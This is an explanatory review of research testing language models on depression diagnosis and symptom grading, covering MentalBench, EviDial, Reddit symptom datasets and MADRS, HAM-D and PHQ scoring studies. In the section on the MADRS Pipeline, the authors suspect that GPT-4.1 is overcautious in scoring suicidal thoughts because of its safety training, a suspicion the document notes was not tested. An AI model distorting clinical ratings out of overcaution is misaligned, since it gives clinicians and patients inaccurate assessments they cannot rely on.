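Song, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalBench*, tested whether models can apply the DSM-5 rules to a patient. With a psychiatrist, they encoded the rules for 23 disorders as a graph, which records each disorder's symptoms, the number and duration it requires, and 87 rules for telling similar disorders apart. They then sampled symptoms and durations from the graph, added details such as age and occupation, and had three language models write up the results as 24,750 cases. Each case comes with four possible diagnoses. There are four kinds:

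- A *complete chart* is a professional summary that meets every requirement. One depression case has eight symptoms over 14 months.
- A *patient's account* is in the first person and in everyday language, and leaves some symptoms out.
- An *ambiguous case* fits two disorders and contains nothing to decide between them, so the correct answer is both.
- A *resolved case* adds the deciding detail, so only one of the two is correct.

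One set of cases involves choosing between major depression and bipolar I disorder, which is defined by at least one manic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy. The patient has had five months of depressed mood, slowing or agitation, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death, along with some manic symptoms. In the ambiguous version, it is unclear whether the manic symptoms ever amounted to a manic episode. In one resolved version, they did not and the patient has no history of mania, so the answer is major depression. In the other, the patient meets the criteria for a manic episode or has had one before, so the answer is bipolar I.

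The table shows the percentage of cases, across all the disorders, that each of six of the 22 models answered correctly. The last column is calculated from the published scores, as explained below.

| Model | Complete chart | Patient's account | Ambiguous | Resolved | Highest likely resolved score if the model ignored the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 91 | 15 | 75 | 43 |
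| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 90 | 22 | 70 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 88 | 35 | 60 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 80 | 40 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85 | 84 | 54 | 29 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 84 | 53 | 9 | 24 |

The ambiguous and resolved scores are hard to interpret separately. A model that always named both disorders would get every ambiguous case right and every resolved case wrong, without using the deciding detail. A model that ignored the detail would answer both kinds of case alike. If it named both disorders in 15% of the ambiguous cases, it would name a single disorder in at most 85% of the resolved ones and pick the right one about half the time, scoring about 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% on the resolved cases, so the detail must have changed many of its answers. Gemma 3 27B scored well below the most it could be expected to score without the detail, and its results give no sign that it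 used the detail.

Models often confused major depression with bipolar disorder and with adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event that does not meet the criteria for a major depressive episode. They also often missed persistent depressive disorder, which requires low mood for at least two years. Song and colleagues think the models failed to apply the two-year rule.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. The scores above come from prompts that told models to choose "one or more" diagnoses for the ambiguous and resolved cases. When Song and colleagues told the models to choose exactly one for the resolved cases, all of them did well. The models could usually tell which disorder fitted better, but many did not rule out the other unless told to choose only one. Clinicians can't rely on such an instruction, because they don't know in advance how many disorders a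 patient has.

The depression example among the patients' accounts has only four symptoms, and so does the bipolar pair, whereas DSM-5 requires five. Song and colleagues left symptoms out on purpose because patients seldom list them all, and an expert review confirmed that the intended diagnosis was still reasonable. But a model that applied the five-symptom rule strictly would conclude that the case establishes none of the four diagnoses, which isn't one of the answer options. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the most plausible label, which is useful, but not that it can apply the rule.

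### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose four people each say, "I haven't slept properly in three weeks." DSM-5 requires two weeks, so a model that only compared the sentence with the criterion would probably mark the symptom as present for all four.

Some criteria include exclusions in their wording. *Towards automated symptoms assessment in mental health* (2019), which reproduces several of the criteria, lists weight loss as a symptom only "when not dieting". The sleep criterion's wording has no exclusion, so the rater has to know what else to ask.

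A new parent who falls asleep as soon as the baby does has broken sleep, not insomnia. A parent who lies awake in a quiet house may well have insomnia, and the clinician should then ask about the other eight symptoms, since depression can begin around childbirth. The PHQ-9 is less strict, so an exhausted parent could truthfully answer "nearly every day" on its sleep item and score 3. A model that gives a 3 has scored the item correctly, but it would be wrong to count that answer towards a diagnosis without asking more.

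Prednisone, a common steroid, often disturbs sleep, and DSM-5 does not count an episode caused by a drug as a major depressive episode. The clinician therefore needs to know whether the patient's sleep problems began soon after the first dose or an increase, whether the patient had been depressed before, and whether the symptoms fade once the treatment ends. If the drug has caused depression and not only poor sleep, the diagnosis is medication-induced depressive disorder. Steroids can also cause mania, so it matters whether the patient feels exhausted or full of energy after three hours' sleep.

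Whether a widow whose husband died three weeks ago can be diagnosed with major depression depends on the edition of the manual. DSM-IV generally ruled out the diagnosis in the first two months after a death unless the symptoms were especially severe. DSM-5 dropped this rule, so her poor sleep can count as a symptom, and she can receive the diagnosis if she has five. It advises clinicians to use their judgement, since grief tends to come in waves and leave self-esteem intact, while depressed mood is more constant. Both editions' rules are probably in a language model's training data, so the model could mix them up. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, includes uncomplicated bereavement three weeks after a spouse's death as a control, alongside cases severe enough for treatment to be a reasonable option.

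Someone who wakes at four in the morning in dread and can't get back to sleep has one symptom of depression, insomnia. Waking early is typical of the form of depression that DSM-5 calls melancholic. But to diagnose depression, a clinician would still have to find four more symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and dread also fits an anxiety disorder.

### Changing one detail

MentalBench tests only two of these distinctions, past mania and duration. Its 23 disorders don't include depression caused by a drug, and the answer to every question is a disorder, so it could not include a healthy new parent.

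In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes to what a person says in a dialogue about depression. They asked whether the dialogue contained no usable evidence, partial evidence, conflicting evidence or sufficient evidence for judging a symptom. Under their rules for sleep, "My mother can't sleep at all" doesn't count because it is about the wrong person, and neither does "I had terrible insomnia in college", which is about the wrong time. "I haven't been sleeping well this week" counts, unless the speaker later adds, "Well, actually I meant last month."

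Xu and colleagues made six kinds of controlled changes and checked whether the raters gave the intended answer. People did so 80–92% of the time, and individual models 4–28%. When the change was to whose symptom it was, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 2 of 11 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. When it was to the time period, Claude was right in 12 of 64 cases and Gemini in 16. For retractions, Claude was right in 4 of 36 and Gemini in 6.

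The models did less badly on denials after the researchers fixed errors in their setup and reran the test. Gemini then recognised 10 of 16 inserted denials as sufficient evidence that the symptom was absent, though Claude recognised none of 5.

The models would probably have scored higher on a simpler test. The four categories are strict, and a model that answered "partial" where Xu and colleagues intended "sufficient" was marked wrong even if it had understood who was speaking and about what. Some of the samples are also very small. Still, people managed the same categories, so the scheme can't explain all of the models' difficulty.

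Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 used the deciding detail in many of MentalBench's resolved cases, which include that detail because the diagnosis depends on it. In EviDial, the detail is often a passing remark that the rater has to connect to something said earlier. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the two studies also used different models and asked for different judgements. A direct test would compare two versions of the same case, one stating the detail in the diagnostic manual's terms and the other mentioning it in passing.

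### What exam-style cases leave out

MentalBench's cases all began as lists of symptoms from the manual, which a language model then turned into prose. Two experts rated a sample of 220 cases, which averaged above 4 out of 5 for naturalness and realism. But a case can sound natural and still consist mostly of sentences that each correspond to a criterion. Real patients also talk about their sons and their jobs, and they may never mention the detail that decides the diagnosis. The generated cases may also express symptoms in the ways that other models recognise most easily. So a high score on MentalBench can't show that a model would pick out the same symptoms from an ordinary conversation, or notice that one was missing.

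Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested five models on spoken interviews with 555 American adults. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, coping and support, but not directly about symptoms. Trained clinicians also gave each person a separate structured diagnostic interview and found major depression in 81 of them. The models read the first set of interviews and answered yes or no to whether each person had depression. GPT-4.1 Mini was right 86% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 85%, Llama 3 80%, DeepSeek 78% and GPT-4o Mini 77%. The best model did barely better than a program that always answered "no", which would have been right 85% of the time.

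Zhu and colleagues also counted certain kinds of words in GPT-4.1 Mini's short explanations of its answers. Language about impairment, such as trouble functioning at work, was more common with "yes" answers, while language about coping, family support or normal functioning was more common with "no" answers. Among the 81 people with depression, explanations for those the model missed mentioned symptoms about as often as explanations for those it identified, but mentioned impairment much less often (0.16 times on average, against 0.57).

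If the model weighs the evidence this way, it departs from DSM-5, which requires distress *or* impairment and doesn't exclude people with supportive families. A depressed teacher who never misses a class can still meet the criteria. But the counts describe the model's explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The keyword counts may also include phrases such as "no reports of low mood" as mentions of a symptom. Because nobody asked these people about their symptoms, even an expert might have struggled to diagnose them from the transcripts.

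An obvious remedy is to let the model question the patient. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two agents (language models that can use tools) built on GPT-5.6 Terra. One interviews the patient and keeps private notes on what it still needs to find out. The other reads the transcript, classifies the evidence as present, denied, unclear or never assessed, and then proposes up to three diagnoses or none. Both can look up the rules in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's counterpart to the DSM.

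On 81 simulated patients held back for testing, the system's first choice was correct in 60.5% of cases, against 51.9% for the same model with a plain prompt. In an earlier comparison on 53 simulated patients, the first choice was correct in 39 cases when both the interviewer and the agent that makes the diagnosis had plain prompts. Replacing only the diagnosing agent raised this to 40, while replacing only the interviewer raised it to 44. This suggests that, for this model, the gain came more from asking better questions than from reasoning more carefully about the answers. Exam-style cases can't measure how well a model asks questions, because they supply the answers in advance.

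Mohammadi and colleagues also interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the interviews and judged that 58 of the transcripts did not support any diagnosis. The specialised diagnostic agent also withheld a diagnosis in 39 of those 58 cases, but the plainly prompted model did so in only 27 and offered a diagnosis in the other 31.

The psychologists saw only what the interviewer had drawn out of the patient. If it never asked about past mania, they and the diagnostic agent could agree on major depression and all be wrong. Their ratings suggest this is a real risk, since they scored the specialised interviewer slightly lower than the plain one on diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred its rapport and flow. *DIPSY* (2026) addresses this by giving simulated patients separate facts about duration, impairment and other diagnostic requirements,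 so researchers can check whether an interviewer uncovers each one.

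## Recognising and grading symptoms in a person's own words

Even after a good interview, a rater has to work out which symptoms the person's ordinary talk describes and how severe each one is. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, using interview transcripts for grading and mostly Reddit posts for recognition.

### Labelling sentences

Testing whether a model recognises symptoms requires sentences that people have already labelled. *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023) describes a set of 21,580 Reddit sentences. Three assessors judged each sentence against one of the 21 symptoms on the BDI-II, and counted it as relevant only if it was about the symptom and also revealed the writer's own state. For loss of energy, they rejected "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" because it states a general fact, and accepted "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting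 for me right now."

The assessors, a psychologist and two computer scientists, found the labelling hard. After they had labelled sentences for three symptoms, the median kappa between pairs of them was 0.38. They met to discuss their disagreements and labelled the same sentences again, which raised the median to 0.55. Over all 21 symptoms, the kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.65. A model therefore has to match, in part, a convention that the assessors agreed on through discussion.

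The sentences came from eRisk, a yearly competition in which research teams build systems that search online posts for signs of mental health problems. In 2023 the systems ranked 3.8 million sentences for each symptom, and the assessors read only those that at least one system had put in its top 50. They never saw descriptions of a symptom that every system missed, so the dataset probably contains too few of the hardest cases.

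*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a later round of the same task, with 17.6 million sentences. This time the assessors also saw the sentences before and after the one they were judging. They counted "I feel quite happy lately" as relevant to sadness because it reveals the writer's state. A system that finds relevant sentences therefore hasn't necessarily found symptoms.

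Agreement between the assessors varied greatly by symptom. At least two of the three accepted 377 sentences about suicidal thoughts, and all three accepted 300 of those. For indecisiveness, at least two accepted 139 sentences, but all three accepted only 50 of them. On average, about nine of the ten sentences that the best system ranked highest for a symptom were relevant by majority vote, but only about five were relevant by unanimous vote.

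Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) used the DSM-5 instead of the BDI-II in *ReDSM5*. They rebuilt 1,484 complete posts from the DepreSym sentences, and a psychologist marked the sentences that supported or contradicted any of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, giving a short reason each time. The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 of the posts, although these posts had come up in the search for BDI-II symptoms. Only one psychologist marked the posts, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

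### Proposing a symptom, then checking it

*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (Li, Barata and colleagues, September 2026) presents a two-step method for recognising symptoms, trained and tested on sentences from ReDSM5.

The method starts with an encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder scores the sentence for each of the nine symptoms, and the highest-scoring symptom becomes the candidate. Li and colleagues trained a larger model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to judge the candidate. This model receives the sentence, the post it came from, the candidate and a short definition based on DSM-5. It gives a preliminary yes or no on the candidate, checks this against the definition, and returns a final answer with an explanation. For "I'm already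 happy with who I am and what I do", the encoder chose worthlessness, presumably because the sentence is about self-worth, and the larger model rejected it.

The table gives F1 scores on 324 test sentences. F1 combines the share of a symptom's sentences that the method found with the share of its findings that were correct. A perfect score is 1. One column gives scores for the choice of candidate alone, averaged over three training runs. The other gives scores from a single run of the whole method, including deciding whether the symptom is present.

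| Symptom | Posts with the symptom in ReDSM5 | F1, choosing the candidate | F1, whole method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 165 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 311 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Fatigue | 124 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Depressed mood | 328 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Sleep problems | 102 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 124 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Appetite or weight change | 44 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
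| Trouble thinking or concentrating | 59 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Slowed or agitated movement | 35 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| No symptom | 392 | – | 0.45 |

The encoder chose the right symptom for 93% of the sentences, but the whole method was right for only 73%. Much of the difference comes from sentences that mention a symptom the writer does not have. In one run, the larger model correctly marked 224 of 244 symptoms as present but only 29 of 80 as absent. Over three runs, it judged presence correctly 78% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "present".

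ChatGPT and GPT-4 also accepted too many sentences as evidence of a symptom when Pérez and Parapar gave them the assessors' instructions in 2023. Of the sentences that all three assessors had accepted, ChatGPT accepted 95% and GPT-4 accepted 93%. But ChatGPT rejected only 51% of the others, and GPT-4 rejected 75%. GPT-4's kappa with individual assessors was 0.52 to 0.54, not far below the assessors' agreement with one another.

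Giving the model a symptom's definition made little difference. Li and colleagues' trained model correctly judged whether a symptom was present 76.6% of the time without a definition, 77.0% with one, and 78.0% when it also checked its answer against the definition. These differences are too small to be reliable on 324 sentences. The model may already have learned the definitions, or its difficulty may be in interpreting the sentences.

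A psychiatrist on the team also rated 32 of the model's explanations without knowing which answers were correct. For how well they fitted the DSM-5, explanations of correct answers averaged about 3.5 out of 5 and those of wrong answers about 2.1, so a weak explanation is some evidence that the answer is wrong. In one case the encoder proposed an unrelated symptom for a sentence about a suicide attempt. The larger model could not correct this because it can only accept or reject the symptom the encoder proposes.

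### Why "I feel sad" is the easier sentence

"I feel sad" clearly describes the writer's present state, using a word from the DSM-5's description of depressed mood. "I don't see the point of getting up" contains no symptom word and might express loss of interest, hopelessness, exhaustion or, in some contexts, a wish not to go on living. If the writer adds "before noon on a Sunday", it probably expresses none of these. If it does express hopelessness, the right label also depends on which rating scale is used.

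A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that recognising symptoms depends heavily on vocabulary. They used an encoder with no training on labelled symptoms to match each sentence to the most similar of nine written definitions. Its F1 was 0.92 for sleep problems and 0.90 for fatigue, but only 0.61 for worthlessness and 0.50 for depressed mood. People who sleep badly usually mention sleep, but people describe low mood in many ways that share no words with the definition. After training on labelled sentences, the encoder reached 0.94 on depressed mood, so a model can learn many of these expressions from examples.

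The remark about getting up may still be harder than most of the test sentences. Li and colleagues removed 47 sentences that expressed two or more symptoms, because their method gives each sentence one label. The psychologist had also identified every remaining sentence as related to a symptom. The task is harder when a model has to find the symptoms in a whole post by itself. The best model in Bao and colleagues' own tests, a very small version of Llama 3.2, reached an F1 of 0.54.

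### Scoring an interview step by step

Grading needs more than one sentence, because a score depends on details such as how long a symptom lasts or how much it interferes with the person's day. Kebe and colleagues' LLAMADRS works as follows:

1. Software transcribes the recording and marks each line as the clinician's or the patient's.
2. A language model matches each of the clinician's questions to one of the ten MADRS items and collects the questions and answers for that item.
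3. The model scores each item separately from that part of the interview, using the prompt with anchors and worked examples, and quotes the lines that support its score.
4. An ordinary program adds up the ten scores.

If a patient reports lying awake from one until three most nights, the model should classify the complaint as reduced sleep, quote it and score it 4. A clinician can then check the score against the quotation.

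Kebe and colleagues first tested the method in January 2025 on 236 interviews with 140 patients. Total scores from Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model (one that anyone can download and run), differed from the clinician's by an average of 3.7 points on a 60-point scale. When the model read the whole transcript instead of only the part about each item, the average error rose to 4.9 points.

By April 2026 Kebe and colleagues had extended the test to 541 interviews and 25 open models. They compared asking the model for a total score with having a program add up the model's item scores. Adding up the item scores reduced the average error from 5.5 points to 3.8 for Qwen 2.5 72B, from 6.8 to 3.8 for GPT OSS 120B, and from 21.1 to 4.0 for QwQ 32B. The drop for QwQ 32B was so large partly because the model often failed to produce a total when asked for one, and each failure counted as a 60-point error.

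Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but this helped little when the prompt was detailed. Kebe and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen 3 Next 80B, one that reasons and one that doesn't. With the definitions, anchors and examples in the prompt, the average error per item was 0.89 points with reasoning and 0.88 without. When the prompt included none of these aids, the average error was 0.97 with reasoning and 1.15 without.

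Even without anchors, the model was off by only about one point. It may have memorised the MADRS or simply judged how bad each complaint sounded, and it could do either without understanding what separates a 2 from a 4 on a particular item.

Errors on individual items can also cancel out in the total, when some scores are too high and others too low. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per item, which adds up to 7.4 points over ten items, but its total was off by only 3.8. Kebe and colleagues treat an average error below 6 points as clinically acceptable, and most of the larger models met this standard. But a model could misjudge several symptoms and still give a patient nearly the right total. The errors also tended to be larger for more severe symptoms, where a mistake is likely to matter most.

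### Errors item by item

In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a small German model, MADRS-BERT, on 65 interviews with patients and 61 artificial ones. They generated the artificial interviews because some scores were rare among the patients.

The table compares its errors with those of Qwen 2.5 72B on the 541 interviews. It also gives the ICC between Qwen and the clinicians in the January 2025 test and, for comparison, the ICC between human raters in a 2006 study that Kebe and colleagues cite.

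| MADRS item | Qwen, average error | MADRS-BERT, average error | ICC, Qwen and clinician | ICC, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sadness | 0.94 | not scored | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reported sadness | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Inner tension | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Reduced sleep | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reduced appetite | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Concentration difficulties | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
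| Lassitude (trouble getting started) | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Inability to feel | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Pessimistic thoughts | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Qwen did best on appetite, where patients can usually say whether they are eating less. It did badly on the inability to feel, the MADRS item closest to anhedonia, which people find harder to describe. Its difficulty with sleep is surprising, because sleep seems just as concrete as appetite. The anchors require the number of hours lost compared with normal sleep, which patients may not mention. Human raters also agreed least about sleep, so some of the difficulty lies in the item or in what patients say about it.

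On these figures, the model comes close to human agreement on appetite, tension and sleep but falls further short on visible sadness and suicidal thoughts. The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, though. The human raters scored different patients in a different study, and the model's ICCs are for the average of two ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating. An ICC of 0.83 for the average of two ratings corresponds to about 0.71 for one. Unless the 2006 figures are also for averaged ratings, the real gap is wider than it looks.

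MADRS-BERT exactly matched the clinician's score for only 35% to 49% of the answers, depending on the item, and came within one point for 79% to 88%. A one-point tolerance is generous on a scale from 0 to 6. If the true scores were spread evenly, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point 43% of the time, with an average error of 1.7. MADRS-BERT did clearly better than this. However, some of its test interviews were artificial, and the symptoms in them may be described more plainly than real patients would describe them.

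### A small model that matches the experts

Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *The MADRS Pipeline*, using 1,602 interviews from clinical trials of depression. They work for Clario, which provides services for clinical trials, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

In their system, described in July 2026, GPT-4.1 divides the transcript by item. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, then scores each part after training on 1,100 of the interviews. On 251 interviews not used in training, its totals correlated at 0.867 with expert reviewers' totals, with an average error of 3.0 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Kebe and colleagues' prompts and no special training, both had correlations of 0.85, with average errors of 4.0 and 4.1 points.

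GPT-4.1's scores correlated more strongly with the reviewers' scores than RoBERTa's did on every individual item except apparent sadness and suicidal thoughts. Fodor and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's safety training makes it overcautious about suicide, but they did not test this.

RoBERTa did better when one model was trained on all ten items than when a separate copy was trained on each. Fodor and colleagues think this is because some cues help predict the score on every item. A patient who answers "No" to a question about a symptom will usually get a low score on it, whatever the symptom, and the words "normal" and "reduced" are similarly informative. Such cues are common because the clinicians follow a script that asks about each symptom directly. A correlation of 0.867 is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the symptoms, since it could achieve much of that correlation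 by learning what kinds of answers go with low scores.

Fodor and colleagues also tested whether a model's scores could reveal mistakes by human raters. In clinical trials, reviewers listen to recordings and flag interviews that a rater has scored badly. A simple program that compared the rater's scores with a reviewer's identified 24 of 30 flagged interviews. With RoBERTa's scores in place of the reviewer's, it identified 8 and wrongly flagged 36 of the 275 sound interviews. The model's errors were too large to show which clinicians were making errors. This comparison used the same interviews for people and model, unlike the one with the 2006 study, so it is better evidence of how the two differ.

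### Other scales, other mistakes

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, tested ChatGPT on the HAMD-21, a 21-item version of the HAM-D. Three senior psychiatric nurses in Taiwan wrote scripts for ten patients, each with a known score on every item. One nurse played the patient while another rated the symptoms. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o in November 2024, then scored a Chinese transcript of each interview three times.

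ChatGPT's totals agreed very well with the scripts (an ICC of 0.97, against 0.99 for the nurses), but it made some odd mistakes. It sometimes gave a 3 on the insomnia and general somatic items, which have a maximum score of 2, and it added up the items wrongly in 10 of the 30 sessions. It also gave all ten patients a 0 for weight loss although their scripts differed, while the nurses scored that item perfectly.

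An impossible score and a wrong sum are failures to follow the form, not to recognise insomnia, and a program that accepts only valid scores and does the arithmetic itself would prevent both. The weight loss error is more worrying because ChatGPT seems to have missed the symptom altogether. Chang and colleagues think it failed to pick up subtle cues in the transcripts. The item contributes so few points that the mistake barely changes the total.

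Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, had seven models read 100 interviews from the public DAIC-WOZ collection and predict how each person had scored each item on the PHQ-8. GPT-4o, the most accurate overall, predicted the exact score 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible scores. Its accuracy ranged from 36% for tiredness to 72% for slowed or restless movement.

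Someone who says "I'm always tired" in a general conversation could mean six days in the past two weeks, which would score 1, or all fourteen, which would score 3. A clinician reading the same transcript would also have to guess, so exact scores are a harsh test of a model's understanding in these interviews.

The 72% for movement is probably among the least informative results, although it looks like the best. When Teferra and colleagues reduced the scores to yes or no, only GPT-3.5 and a model from Cohere did better than chance on this item. Most people in the sample probably didn't have this symptom, so a model could score well by nearly always rating it absent.

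All of these grading studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest general-purpose model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may well make fewer arithmetic and formatting errors, but it is less clear how much better they would grade symptoms that the transcript does not cover.

### What a transcript leaves out

DSM-5 counts slowed or agitated movement as a symptom only if other people can observe it. Someone who writes "I feel like I'm wading through mud" may be describing fatigue, and nothing in the text shows whether they move slowly. This helps explain why the symptom has the lowest F1 score in Li and colleagues' results. The encoder most often confused it with fatigue and depressed mood. The symptom is also rare in the data, with only six examples in the test of the whole method, so the score is very uncertain.

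Apparent sadness on the MADRS is a similar case, because the rater scores how sad the patient looks and sounds. Weber and colleagues left it out of their model for this reason. Kebe and colleagues kept it, and the clinicians in their interviews asked patients what other people say about their appearance. Such secondhand reports are a poor substitute for seeing the patient's face, and the item was still among the hardest for nearly every model.

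Text can still preserve traces of behaviour. Chang and colleagues' transcripts recorded pauses and hesitations. On the HAM-D item for slowing, ChatGPT's ICC with the scripts was 0.84 and the nurses' was 0.64, even though the nurses had watched the patients. With ten acted patients, this difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that a model would lose less information if transcribers noted long silences and slow speech.

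### When people play their symptoms down

People can also hide symptoms in what they say or write. The psychiatrist Gerard Anmella, commenting for the Science Media Centre in Spain, describes a South Korean study in which models such as GPT-3.5 read 1,064 young adults' completions of sentences such as "I am...". The models identified depression and suicide risk correctly more than 70% of the time. They missed some people who had reported depression elsewhere but masked or minimised it in their sentences. Anmella points out that a clinician would also have trouble identifying these people if they did not open up.

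The MADRS scores sadness twice, once as the patient reports it and once as the rater sees it. A patient who says "I'm fine, really" in a flat voice with downcast eyes can get a low score on the first item and a high score on the second from a clinician in the room. A model that reads only the transcript has to judge both from the same words. It may score both low, and the total will then be too low because the patient hid the illness well.

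Patients sometimes play down a symptom but still give evidence of its severity. A patient might say, "My sleep's not too bad, I suppose. I'm up from about two until five most nights, but you get used to it." The tone suggests a mild problem, but three hours awake is more than enough for a 4 on the MADRS sleep item. A model that follows the tone would score this patient lower than someone who complains bitterly about losing half an hour, although the scale's anchors call for a higher score. Researchers could test for this by changing the tone of real answers while keeping the facts the same. None of the grading studies above did so, and their averages do not show whether the models rely on tone or on the anchors.

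## Rating interviews that ask the scale's own questions

In most of the interviews in the grading studies, a clinician asked about each symptom in turn, and the model read the answers. Kebe and colleagues' models scored the MADRS from conversations in which a clinician was administering it, and Weber and colleagues also used structured interviews. A model can do well on such a test without being very good at recognising depression.

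Suppose a clinician asks, "Do you sleep badly?", the patient says "Yes", and the clinician marks "sleeps badly" as present. A model reading the transcript only has to notice the "yes" to mark it as present too. If the patient misunderstood the question, or is being woken by a newborn, the two ratings agree even though both are wrong.

Agreement of this kind is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. In psychology, the criterion is the score used to check a prediction. Criterion contamination occurs when the criterion and the prediction come partly from the same information. They then share mistakes as well as facts, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it is.

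### Two interviews with the same people

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested how large the effect is. Trainee clinical psychologists gave 110 people at an American university two interviews in one session. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied Reddit sentences.)

The life-history interview came first. It resembled a first appointment, with 31 broad questions about education, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and coping. The diagnostic interview followed, with ten yes-or-no questions, one for each DSM-5 symptom and one about distress or impairment. The criterion was the number of symptoms marked as present, from 0 to 10.

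Three models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, then read each transcript and answered the ten questions. Their instructions were to look for evidence from the past two weeks, quote it, and answer "no" if a symptom never came up. Li, Hussain and colleagues call the test on the diagnostic interview a Mirror evaluation, because the interview's questions mirror the criterion, and the test on the life history a Non-Mirror evaluation. The participants had also filled in the PHQ-9 before either interview, so the models' estimates could be compared with a separate measure.

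| Model | Correlation with diagnostic score: diagnostic interview | Correlation with diagnostic score: life history | F1: diagnostic interview | F1: life history | Correlation with PHQ-9: diagnostic interview | Correlation with PHQ-9: life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

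The diagnostic interview gave the models a large advantage in predicting its own score but almost none in predicting the PHQ-9. If the interview had contained much more information about the severity of people's depression, the models should have predicted the PHQ-9 better too.

Li, Hussain and colleagues therefore treat the 0.90 as a measure of reliability, because the model was acting as a second scorer of one interview. Correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 are normal for that. They treat the 0.57 as a measure of validity, because the model's estimate and the criterion came from different conversations. Psychologists usually count a correlation above 0.30 as good when two different methods measure the same thing, and above 0.50 when the methods are alike, as with two questionnaires. By that standard 0.57 is a strong result, and it shouldn't be judged against the 0.90.

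The internal consistency of the ten answers in the diagnostic interview also supports this reading. It was 0.66, a rough estimate of how much of the score is free of random error. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with an independent measure should not exceed the square root of its reliability, here about 0.81. The models reached a correlation of 0.90, which makes sense if they were reproducing the score's errors along with its information. Internal consistency often underestimates reliability, so this evidence is only suggestive.

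### Weak points in the comparison

Few of the participants were depressed. They averaged 1.83 of the ten symptoms and 5.6 points on the PHQ-9, just inside the mild band. A program that answered "no" to every question would therefore have been right about 82% of the time. The models reading life histories were right 76% to 79% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo found 40% of the symptoms that were present, and only 37% of the symptoms it reported were really there. (Those two figures alone would give an F1 of about 0.38, so the published 0.52 is probably an average calculated in some other way.)

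So the models could rank people by overall severity from a life history, which a program that always answers "no" cannot do, but they were poor at identifying which symptoms a person had. The 0.57 is evidence of validity only for the total score.

Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable answers based on the text the models were given. One participant described a healthy appetite in the life-history interview, so the model answered "no", but the participant then reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview. The models also made real mistakes. They often took past distress for present distress, and in one case they counted a remark about a family history of mental illness as evidence of a current symptom. Models in the EviDial tests also had trouble identifying who had a symptom and when.

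The life-history interview also included some of the criterion's questions, with direct questions about sleep and appetite in 97% of the cases analysed. To check whether this mattered, Li, Hussain and colleagues recalculated the correlations with one symptom left out at a time. Leaving out appetite changed almost nothing, and leaving out sleep lowered the correlation by about 0.04. This is reassuring, although they do not report leaving out both at once.

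The PHQ-9 and the diagnostic score correlated at only 0.58, so even a model that copied the diagnostic score perfectly would have reached 0.58 against the PHQ-9. The 0.53 from the diagnostic interview was close to the most that accurate scoring could achieve. GPT-4 Turbo, reading a life history, came about as close to the PHQ-9 as the interviewers' own scoring did. But with 110 people, a correlation of 0.55 has a margin of error from about 0.40 to 0.67, so the sample is too small to tell which source is better.

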